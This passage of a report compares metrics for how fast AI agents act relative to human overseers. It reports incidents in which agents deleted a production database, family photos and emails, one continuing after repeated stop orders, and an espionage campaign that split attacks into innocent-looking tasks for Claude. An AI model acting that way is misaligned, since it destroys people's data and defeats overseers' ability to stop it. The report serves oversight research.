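# Choosing metrics for the speed gap between AI agents and human overseers

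## What live intervention requires and what each metric counts

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It runs code, edits files, searches the web or sends messages, then uses the results to choose its next action. Agents often act faster than a person can follow, and they produce text faster than a person can read, but many safeguards assume that a human can step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The size of the measured speed gap depends on whether one counts every action, only the actions with serious consequences, the text a reviewer has to read, or the time an agent runs between stops.

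In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move a website to Amazon's cloud on the evening of 26 February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Grigorev saw a long list of resources being created even though the infrastructure already existed, so he stopped the agent and asked why. Terraform had no record of the existing servers because that record was on his old computer. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

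The agent started deleting the duplicates. Grigorev fetched the old record, and he did not notice when the agent unpacked it over the current one. The agent then wrote that it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be cleaner. This seemed logical to him, so he let it run. The command deleted a course platform's production database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with the automated backups.

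Grigorev doesn't say how many tool calls (requests by the model to run a tool) the agent made, but dozens would be normal. *TraceDance* (2026), a project that builds tests from records of real agent use, reports an average of 52.4 tool calls per Claude Code session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions by 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The mean was 101 calls per session and the median was 25, so a few very long sessions pull the mean up.

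### Actions, steps, turns and checkpoints

An action is one tool call, such as a command, a file edit, or a sent message. A step is one run of the model together with the tool calls it produces. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times Claude Code's work this way. A session is the whole conversation and may hold many turns.

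An example from Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* shows how the units differ. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and runs the tests again, then reports success. That makes five actions, four steps (the last one contains only text) and one turn. The guide uses "turn" for what this report calls a step, so it counts four turns.

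A checkpoint is a point where the agent cannot continue until a person responds, such as a permission prompt or a question that the agent waits on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word differently, to mean a snapshot of a file that lets the user undo an edit. These snapshots cover only file changes, so they cannot reverse anything the agent did to a remote database or a live deployment.

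A consequential action changes something people care about outside the agent's own workspace. An irreversible action is a consequential action that nobody can undo with an acceptable amount of time, effort and money. People will disagree about how much is acceptable. For example, Grigorev did get his database back, but it took 24 hours, a long call with Amazon's support staff, and a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

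### Three kinds of oversight

A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the work afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, who interviewed 17 experienced developers, split things somewhat differently. They describe real-time monitoring and post hoc review, and before those two they put the limits a developer configures in advance and the planning that developer and agent do together. Both of these early forms shape what the agent will do, but nobody is stepping into a running task. (A limit such as "ask before deleting anything" does create checkpoints later on.)

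Live intervention means stopping or redirecting an agent mid-task, early enough to change the outcome. A person can do this at an approval prompt or by interrupting the agent. The agent waits at an approval prompt, so the person can take ten seconds or an hour, but someone who watches and interrupts has to read, think and act while the agent keeps going.

Reviewing an agent's work after a task is not live intervention, because the agent has already taken all its actions by then. Such a review can still prevent a good deal of harm, for instance when a reviewer rejects faulty code before it reaches users.

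Product settings partly determine which kind of oversight a person does. In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as requiring users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's guide, interactive terminal sessions in more recent versions start in "auto" mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. A user who never changes the settings has therefore gone from approving each action to watching the agent work, or not watching it at all.

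### The stages of live intervention

Interrupting a running agent requires a sequence of steps. A sign of trouble must become visible, and a person must notice it, understand it, decide to stop the agent, and issue the stop. The stop must then take effect. An attempt can fail at any step, and there are real cases of failure at each one.

Sometimes an overseer sees no sign that they need to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 documented failures between people and AI agents. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

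In Grigorev's session, noticing something did not always mean understanding it. He noticed the long list of resources and asked a question that led him to the cause. He missed the unpacking of the archive. He read the announcement of `terraform destroy` but took it for a clean-up of duplicates. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who complained about the same gap between noticing and understanding. Logs showed them a failed command or a compilation error without the chain of events behind it, so they had to reconstruct the cause themselves. They also found the available corrections too coarse, because letting the agent continue could spread the error, while a restart threw away good work.

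The last stage, when the agent actually stops, is easy to overlook because issuing a stop command feels like stopping the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It lost that instruction while compressing a long conversation and began deleting. According to a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes on his weblog, Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 PM, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told the agent to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It kept deleting, and she had to run to her computer to kill the process. Wang and colleagues report that by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

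Delays of this kind can partly result from how a stop reaches an agent. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call. Anthropic explains that a typed correction waits until the running calls finish, and Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in their logs, where a message sent mid-run arrives with the next tool result. So a user who types "stop" during a long command may reach the model only after the command has finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. It defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with no way for the agent to tamper with the mechanism. Reversal is repair more than live intervention, which has to come before the damage.

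These stages define two durations. Response time is how long it takes a person to notice a problem, understand it, and decide to stop the agent, and for the stop to take effect. Time to harm runs from the first visible sign of the problem to irreversible damage. On one view, a rate means little until someone compares these two durations.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a general framework for human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. Their term for the live kind is real-time oversight: continuous monitoring, with the power to halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs. They keep it apart from slower kinds, in which developers retrain a system or compliance officers enforce rules. For monitoring they name three preconditions, and for intervention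 two:

- Information availability: the relevant cues are accessible and observable, and they arrive in time.
- Information detection: the overseer can notice those cues and tell them apart from everything else on the screen.
- Information interpretation: the overseer weighs the cues correctly and judges how likely and how severe the problem is.
- Oversight capability: the overseer has the authority, the skills, the willingness and a correct picture of the situation, and can coordinate with any other overseers.
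- Intervention feasibility: an intervention is available, applies to the situation at hand, and addresses the risk.

Intervention feasibility is the condition most directly related to speed. Gaube and colleagues say it depends on how often someone has to intervene; the attention, time or physical resources required; the economic and reputational losses, including those from delay; how urgent the matter is; the risk of doing nothing or of intervening wrongly; and the policies that govern the process. Most of these factors appear in the cases above. For example, Yue's dash to her computer took physical effort, and stopping a Terraform command halfway is risky because it can leave infrastructure half built.

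The stages map onto this list fairly well. A visible sign corresponds to availability, noticing it to detection, and understanding it to interpretation. Deciding on and issuing a stop involves both capability and feasibility. The framework has no separate entry for the stop taking effect, so that stage also falls under feasibility. The framework also doesn't define any quantities to measure, which are needed to tell whether a particular agent is too fast for a particular overseer.

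### Four metrics and a test

| Metric | Unit | Data needed | Stage it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw action rate: all actions, whatever their effect | Actions per minute | A log with the time of each tool call | Noticing: how quickly possible signs go past |
| Rate of consequential or irreversible actions | Such actions per minute or per session | The same log, the content of each call, and a judgement about its effect | Deciding and stopping: how often a stop would matter |
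| Reading load: the text a reviewer must read to judge an action | Words or tokens, per action or per minute | The text that the reviewer sees | Understanding |
| Checkpoint interval: how long the agent runs between two checkpoints | Seconds or minutes | The times at which the agent halted for a person and resumed | Deciding: how long the person goes without a guaranteed opening |

A token is the unit in which language models read and write, about three quarters of an English word.

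Raw action rate is the easiest of these metrics to compute. Claude Code and Codex both keep a timestamped log of every session by default, as Zhu and colleagues note, so the rate is the number of tool calls divided by the number of minutes. The result depends on how simultaneous calls are counted, since an agent can run several read-only calls at once. It also depends on whether subagents are included. Their tool calls don't appear in the main conversation, which receives only a summary of their work, so a count from that conversation alone will be too low.

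Counting consequential actions requires a judgement about each tool call. Anthropic used its model Claude to label 998,481 calls for risk, reversibility and human involvement. The labelling is hard, and Anthropic could not tell whether many of the riskier actions were real or part of a test. Counting also requires the content of the calls. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of tool inputs and outputs from their public dataset to protect privacy, so the timing is still available but it is very hard to tell what any action changed. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 635,886 sessions by agents running on GitHub, includes the arguments and result of every call.

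Measuring reading load requires deciding which text to count. This could include the proposed command, the changed lines of code, the command's output, and the agent's own explanation. Token counts from a log are a convenient but flawed substitute. The output totals that Zhu and colleagues used include the model's reasoning, which a reviewer cannot read in the logs because it is encrypted there.

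Turn length is the closest logged quantity to the checkpoint interval, but the two differ because a turn can also end when the user interrupts, which is not a checkpoint. Logs can also make users seem present when they were not. In the sessions behind *TraceDance*, users wrote about 75% of the inputs logged as theirs in Claude Code, but only 31% in OpenClaw. The software around the agent generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled wake-ups.

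Each of these metrics should separate sessions in which a person could have stopped the agent in time from sessions in which they could not. It counts in a metric's favour if some threshold divides the two groups, and against it if a session from each group gets a similar score.

The wording "could have" is deliberate. Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run after the agent had announced it, so a count of successful stops would record a failure, although he arguably had a chance to intervene and misread it. Yue noticed the problem, understood it and ordered the agent to stop, all within minutes, but she could not stop it from her phone. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what each person saw, when they reacted and when the stop command reached the agent, and such records are scarce. The agent logs that Zhu and colleagues describe include messages, tool calls and results, but not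 where the user was looking. Wang and colleagues point out that the interaction between person and system is among the least consistently recorded parts of public incident reports.

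## The case for counting every action per minute

Agent logs record the time of every tool call, so a researcher can calculate a session's raw action rate months later, even if nobody watched the session. *AgentLogs* alone holds 28.5 million tool calls, which a program can count without anyone reading them.

Counting also needs no judgement about importance. Two people who agree on what a call is will get the same count, though they will disagree about whether some calls are consequential, such as installing a package or pushing code to a branch nobody uses. The count also works for very different agents, because a coding agent and an agent that clicks through a desktop both make tool calls, even though they can break different things.

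The best argument for the metric is that it helps show whether a person can approve every action. Suppose an agent makes *r* calls a minute and a person needs *t* seconds to judge each one. The person can keep up only while *r* × *t* is at most 60. At 2 calls a minute, the person has 30 seconds for each call, and at 60 a minute, one second. A person can't judge 60 calls a minute, whatever the calls do. A company that promises human approval of every action by such an agent either isn't delivering it or is slowing the agent to a human pace.

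Some evidence suggests that people don't approve most calls one by one. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could compare each call's total time with the time the tool itself ran. The difference includes any wait for permission. Across 253,391 calls, the median difference was 0.13 seconds and the 90th percentile was 0.24 seconds, so for at least nine in ten calls, nobody had time to read the command and approve it before the tool ran. Some of these users had probably given blanket permission earlier. The difference reached 10 seconds only at the 99th percentile, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, by a person or an automatic check, explain part of that tail.

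### Three rates from one set of logs

Zhu and colleagues collected the *TraceLab* logs from their own daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs contain 432,510 tool calls in 357,161 steps and record the durations of sessions, requests and steps. A session can stay open for days, while a request runs from the user's message to the agent's final answer, so it is close to a turn.

Each unit gives a different action rate:

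- Over whole sessions, the agents made 101.4 calls in 8.2 hours on average, or about 0.2 calls a minute.
- While working on a request, they made 10.8 calls in 4.3 minutes on average, or about 2.5 a minute.
- At the median step time, the model ran for 4.9 seconds and the tools for 0.1 seconds. An agent that kept this up would take 12 steps a minute.

The highest figure is about 60 times the lowest, although all three come from the same logs. A company could truthfully report 0.2 to make its agents look slow or 12 to make them look fast.

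Most of the gap comes from idle time. In the average session, 92.3% of the time went to waiting for the human, 3.3% to the model and 4.8% to the tools. (The median session lasted only 5.1 minutes, but the longest 1% stayed open for more than 206 hours.) Excluding the waiting multiplies the rate by about 12, and there is no obvious way to exclude only some of it. Zhu and colleagues also tried capping each pause at one hour, which cut the average session to 1.8 hours and raised the rate more than fourfold, to about 0.9 calls a minute.

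The rest of the gap, a factor of almost five, comes from using the median step time instead of the mean. The median was roughly 5 seconds, but a few long calls raised the mean to 28.3. Calls longer than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but took 85% of total tool time. A mean of 28.3 seconds and 1.2 calls per step again gives 2.5 calls a minute. The rates of 2.5 and 12 therefore describe the same work, in which the agent alternates between runs of steps about five seconds apart and pauses of several minutes while a build or test finishes.

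The figure of 12 is rougher than the other two. It is the sum of two medians, which only approximates the median of the sum, and it counts steps where the others count calls. But it is probably closest to what a person watching the screen would experience most of the time. The session rate is the least useful for judging oversight, because most of the time it includes is time the agent spent waiting for the person.

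These numbers also limit the claim that approving every action is impossible. A developer who spent ten seconds on each of the 10.8 calls in an average request would add 1.8 minutes to a 4.3-minute job, which is irritating but feasible. For the busiest 1% of requests, which had 113 calls or more, approving every call at that pace would take about 19 minutes or more of continuous work. These figures don't show whether people would still be reading properly by the end.

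### Copilot and other production traces

The *TraceLab* developers were researchers who build computer systems, so their habits may be unusual. Within weeks, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed with a much larger set of logs in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*. They analysed a sample of one week's records from June 2026 for GitHub Copilot's coding agent in two Microsoft code editors. The sample covers 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls.

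| Time in the denominator | Zhu and colleagues (Claude Code, Codex) | Liu and colleagues (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean session, idle time included | 101.4 calls in 8.2 hours: 0.2 a minute | 43.6 calls in 62.6 minutes: 0.7 a minute |
| Mean request or turn | 10.8 calls in 4.3 minutes: 2.5 a minute | 7.6 calls in 6.6 minutes: 1.2 a minute |
| Median model time plus median tool time | 4.9 + 0.1 seconds: 12 steps a minute | 5.3 + 0.2 seconds: 11 steps a minute |

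The choice of denominator matters here too, though it changes the rate about 16-fold instead of 60-fold. The pace of a single step is nearly the same in both studies, so a step every five or six seconds seems typical of mid-2026 coding agents, not specific to the 43 researchers. The rates differ most for whole sessions, where they depend heavily on how long people leave a window open. Copilot's rate per turn is about half of *TraceLab*'s, partly because of a minority of very long turns. The median Copilot turn had 4 calls and lasted 63 seconds, or 3.8 calls a minute.

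Comparing systems is harder than the case for counting suggests, because researchers use the same words for different things. A session in *AgentLogs* is one run of the agent in response to one instruction, which Liu and colleagues call a turn. *AgentLogs* reports that GitHub's cloud agent made 45.6 tool calls per session. The matching figure for Copilot inside an editor is 7.6 calls per turn, not 43.6 per session, so the cloud agent made about six times as many calls per instruction.

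*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a different unit, the iteration, which can contain several actions. The study covers 7,581 code changes proposed by the same cloud agent. In the change used as an illustration, the agent's first run went through 45 iterations in just under 17 minutes, or 2.7 a minute. In 58% of all cases, no developer sent the agent further instructions after assigning the task.

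The records can differ even within one company. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 workloads in the summer of 2026. Three of the four log each run of the model, while the coding workload logs tool and session events. To calculate a single action rate for all four, an analyst would first have to decide how to convert one kind of record into the other.

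### An agent making several requests a second

The highest well-documented rate comes from an attack that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, in which a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. The attackers' software split each intrusion into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude, which worked on different targets at the same time.

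At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Two requests per second is 120 a minute, ten times the *TraceLab* figure for the median step and almost 50 times the average working rate. Anthropic does not define a request, so the comparison with tool calls is loose. Its first public summary said "thousands of requests per second", which overstated the rate perhaps a thousandfold. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. Other striking action rates published without logs may contain similar errors.

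By comparison, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. The attackers approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Nobody could have approved each request, since a thousand approvals at ten seconds each would take almost three hours.

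In this investigation, Anthropic treated the raw action rate as proof that the model was acting autonomously, since no human hacker could have typed that quickly. Together with the volume and pattern of the activity, the rate also supported the estimate that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An investigator can make this kind of inference without understanding any individual request, which mattered here because the attackers had designed each task to look innocent by itself.

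The same case also shows that a high rate does not determine whether a person can step in. The attackers and Anthropic faced the same agents making the same number of requests a second. The attackers could redirect or halt the operation at each approval, because the agents stopped there and waited. Anthropic wanted to stop the operation but had no such approval points. It had to detect the activity first, and then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

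### Actions per minute in StarCraft

Players of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides build and command armies in real time, measured speed this way long before AI agents existed. They count mouse clicks and key presses to get actions per minute (APM). Professionals exceed 300 APM, according to Scientific American.

In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft 2 professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5-0 each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), which DeepMind called "significantly lower than the professional players", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678. On these numbers, AlphaStar won by playing better rather than faster.

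Many viewers complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human, as Korzekwa (2019) recounts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Korzekwa thinks the complaint is mostly correct, but that the comparison is harder than it looks.

One problem was bursts of speed, because StarCraft has long quiet stretches and short battles, and speed matters most in the battles. An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:AlphaStar (software)* read the broadcast's counter during one fight and reported about 1,000 APM for several seconds, with moments above 1,500. This informal reading of the video would put AlphaStar at roughly four to five times its own average while it was winning the game. According to a comment by Young in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the critic Aleksi Pietikäinen similarly argued that AlphaStar's bursts reached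 two or three times the rate of Serral, the fastest human player.

The other problem was what counted as an action. Human players click the same spot repeatedly, partly from habit, so a good share of their APM has no effect. Players also use a second measure, effective actions per minute, which leaves out redundant clicks. A contributor to the forum thread *[Link] Did AlphaStar just click faster?* argued that only effective actions should count, and that most or all of AlphaStar's clicks were effective. If all of them were, MaNa's effective rate would fall below AlphaStar's 280 if only 28% of his clicks were redundant, and TLO's would if 59% were.

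In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a new version of AlphaStar that viewed the map through a camera, as people do, and had stronger limits on how often it could act, which DeepMind had worked out with TLO. The accompanying paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that the game's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the game. DeepMind had defended the first version with an average, but it defended this one with peak APM, which the paper reports was now substantially lower than that of humans.

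Averages cause the same problem for oversight as they did in the StarCraft dispute, even though that dispute was about whether a contest was fair and an overseer isn't competing with the agent. A developer who hears that an agent makes 2.5 calls a minute will expect 24 seconds between calls, but the next step will usually be finished in about five seconds.

### Calls that are not alike

Counting every action treats all calls as equal, even though some do far more than others. A coding agent can write a script that renames ten thousand files and run it with a single command, which the log counts as one call, the same as looking at one file. The agents that run the longest commands can also have the lowest rates. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, tested ten agent applications, including one that does machine learning research. Running experiments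 took up 90% of that agent's running time, and its tasks could last several hours. An overseer who judged it by its calls per minute would think it was doing very little.

Engineers are likely to make action rate a worse measure of an agent's work, for reasons unrelated to oversight. Zhu and colleagues recommend combining several tool calls into one, because frequent switching between the model and its tools wastes time. An agent redesigned this way would do the same work with fewer actions per minute.

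Product design can also raise the count. Codex moves long jobs into the background and then checks on them, and each check is another call. About 24% of the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues timed used `write_stdin`, a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. These checks probably explain part of the difference in *TraceLab*, where Codex made about 183 calls per session and Claude Code about 53.

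Parallel work also inflates the count, though usually not by much in ordinary coding. Liu and colleagues found that 93% of Copilot's batches of tool calls contained a single call, and most of the others had two or three, though the largest had 108. Almost all the parallel calls were reads and searches, since an agent that edits files or runs commands in parallel risks interfering with its own work. Subagents are a bigger problem. Ten agents that each make 2.5 calls a minute make 25 in total, which leaves a person overseeing all ten 2.4 seconds per call.

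A more common complaint is that most calls are harmless. In the Copilot data, opening a file made up 35% of all calls, and searching code or file names another 13%. Including a few other lookup tools, about half of all calls used tools that can only read. The true share of read-only calls is higher, since many of the terminal commands (17% of calls) also just list or print things. Irreversible actions are a tiny fraction of calls. If an overseer only needs to worry about those, the raw rate greatly exaggerates how fast the overseer has to be.

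This objection is strong when a developer's agent is working on the developer's own code, but weaker elsewhere. In the espionage campaign, the aim was to obtain private data, and much of the harm was done once Claude had read and copied it. Reads can also give early warning. An agent that opens a file of passwords may go on to use them, and an overseer who ignores reads will often learn about the problem later.

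The raw rate can also fall just when something goes wrong. In the Copilot data, the slowest 5% of failed terminal commands took at least 48 times as long as the 95th-percentile successful command. Failures also set off long chains of retries, which occurred in about 9% of turns and had a median of 36 model runs. These retries raise the total number of calls, but each failed call may take much longer, so someone watching only calls per minute could miss that the agent is struggling.

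Finally, some agents are slow. Agents that operate a computer through its screen take a screenshot, reason about it, click, and then usually wait before looking again. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the screenshot and the action averages 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, and ranges from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds on Android phones. The OSWorld scripts then add a fixed pause of up to 10 seconds. These delays allow about 4 to 9 actions a minute, which is slower than many people click.

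An agent this slow helps its overseer less than its action rate implies, even though the speed gap seems reversed, with the human waiting for the machine. Six seconds of reasoning before a click on "Send" is of little use to a person who can't see which button the agent has chosen until it clicks. The delay also causes errors, because the screen may change while the agent is still reasoning about an old picture of it. Su and colleagues cite a finding that a pop-up appearing during this delay can lower task success by 47%.

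### Peak rates and fleet totals

Defenders of the raw rate can fix some of these problems and keep the simple count. For example, they can report both the average and the peak, meaning the most calls in any window of, say, one minute. This would have settled much of the AlphaStar argument, and it would distinguish an agent that works steadily at 2.5 calls a minute from one that makes 20 in a burst and then waits for a test to finish. A one-second window would be too short, because the batch of 108 parallel calls would count as 6,480 a minute, although the agent may only have been opening 108 files. A window about as long as a person needs to react would be more sensible.

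Another fix is to add up the calls of all the agents one person is responsible for. A developer running five agents at the average *TraceLab* rate has 12.5 calls a minute to oversee, even though no single agent is especially fast. The total also includes subagents' calls if their logs are available.

Across the whole service, the sampled Copilot week averaged about 77,000 tool calls a minute, day and night. No team of people could read these as they happen, so any live oversight at that scale has to rely on software that picks out a few calls for human attention. The service-wide total is good evidence for that conclusion but much weaker evidence about any one user, because the calls were spread over millions of people who were each looking at their own screen.

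Fleet totals also include work that no person started. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), a study of a large production platform, found that agents had triggered 35.8% of tasks. These tasks were lighter than those started by users and spread more evenly around the clock, while users' tasks followed the working day. Some of the agents' calls will therefore have come when few people were at their desks. An employer that counted user-started and agent-started work separately could estimate how much activity needs someone on duty at night.

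Peaks and totals improve the count of calls, but they can't measure how much any single call does. When Grigorev's agent ran `terraform destroy`, it added one to the action count, the same as if it had opened a text file.

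## The case for counting only consequential or irreversible actions

A person overseeing an agent doesn't need to follow every file it opens or every test it runs. Reading the wrong file wastes a few seconds, but deleting a customer's records or emailing the wrong people causes a problem that outlasts the session. On this view, an overseer should count only the actions that can do damage.

Counting only consequential or irreversible actions matches how live intervention works. If an agent reads thirty files and then sends one message, the time to intervene is just before the message goes out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that human attention belongs before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, because constant approval leads to fatigue and superficial consent. Anthropic similarly advises against rules that make people approve every action, because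 it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

How much this lowers the count depends on which actions qualify. Many actions change something, fewer change something people care about, and very few are impossible to undo.

### How rare irreversible actions are

The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, then scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

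Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The highest average it lists is 6.0, for building hidden backdoors that steal API keys, though Anthropic believes many such thefts were tests.

Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

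These labels have several limits:

- The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. Being involved "in some way" is also much weaker than being able to stop the action.
- Claude judged each call separately, so the data can't show whether several calls added up to something harmful, or how close together the irreversible ones came.
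- Anthropic couldn't see any human review that customers carried out in their own systems.
- The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. If none of those were irreversible, the share among all other calls would be about 1.6%.

Even so, 0.8% is a small share. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues logged took about 12 steps a minute at their typical pace and made 2.5 calls a minute averaged over a whole request. If 0.8% of these actions were irreversible, an overseer would face one about every ten minutes at the faster rate and one about every fifty minutes at the slower rate. A median session of 25 calls would usually contain none.

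This arithmetic combines two populations, since the 0.8% covers all kinds of agents using Anthropic's API, while the rates come from 43 developers writing code. The share for coding agents may well be lower, because much of their work is on files with a saved history. An agent that answers customers' emails could take an irreversible action every few calls. The results are accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

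### Which errors sink a task

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines which of an agent's mistakes matter, using a set of simulated customer-service tasks called τ-bench. The agent handles airline bookings or shop orders, and another language model plays the customer. The study separates steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from steps that only gather information. The state-changing steps made up 14–18% of the total.

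They then compared runs with a successful run of the same task and counted how many more or fewer steps of each type a run contained. A logistic regression estimated how much each extra mismatch cut the odds of success:

| Model | Airline: state-changing | Airline: information only | Retail: state-changing | Retail: information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
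| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so these cuts are not percentage-point drops in the success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. A 96% cut lowers the odds to 0.16 to 1, or a 14% success rate. A 19% cut leaves the success rate at 76%.

The gap is large for all three models, but part of it comes from how τ-bench grades runs. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the expected one, so a run with a missing or extra change will usually fail. The regression also uses only the number of steps, so an agent that cancels the wrong flight instead of the right one has a mismatch of zero. The results are decent evidence that extra reads are mostly harmless, but weaker evidence about how much damage a bad write does.

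Cuadron and colleagues also built a safeguard that asks the user to confirm before each state-changing step and reminds the agent of the relevant rules. Asking only at those steps limits interruptions to about one turn in six. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmation alone and to 78.7% with both confirmation and reminders. Stronger models gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the corrected retail tasks (81.0%, down from 82.3%). The simulated customer answered every request for confirmation, and it's unclear whether real customers would answer as carefully.

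One step in six is about twenty times 0.8%. The two figures cover different kinds of work, but they also use different definitions. Changing a seat reservation, for example, alters a record, but the airline can usually change it back. Anyone could quote either figure as the rate of "consequential" actions, so that rate depends on the definition, much as the raw action rate depends on the denominator.

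### More tools that change things

Agents are also gaining access to more tools that can change things, so a share measured in early 2026 may not last. The usual evidence comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Claude sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that directly modify something. The last group, "action" tools, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

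The 27% and 65% are shares of software downloads, not of tool calls. Stein had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (the packages that contain the tools) and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. A developer who tries a browser tool once therefore counts the same as one whose agent uses it all day. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The "action" category is also broad enough to include editing a file, so the 65% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.8% as if both measured risk.

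The trend still indicates what agents can do. Among tools from registered companies, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as systems administration, but finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

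Nobody seems to have established how many irreversible actions a person overseeing agents can handle, or whether one every ten minutes is too many. Operators of refineries and chemical plants have a similar job, though. Software monitors thousands of measurements and raises an alarm when one needs a human response. The main guides for these alarms are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

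IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their thresholds together:

- Averaged over normal operation, the target is about 1 alarm per ten minutes for each operator console. About 2 is sub-optimal and more than 2 is poor.
- In the busiest ten minutes, the target is 10 alarms or fewer, and more than 20 is poor.
- An alarm flood starts when there are more than 10 alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

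The average is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover before taking on the next one. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, and notes that such targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides. EEMUA's thresholds here come from its 1999 and 2013 editions; the current fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

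The limit for busy periods has somewhat better experimental support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study that filmed operators dealing with emergencies in a training simulator and estimated that each alarm took them about 49 seconds. Given the finding that people shouldn't be busy more than 80% of the time, an operator can handle about one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes.

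Here is how the different counts compare with these limits, using the two rates from the coding logs:

| What the overseer counts | Per ten minutes, at 2.5 a minute | Per ten minutes, at 12 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 25 | 120 |
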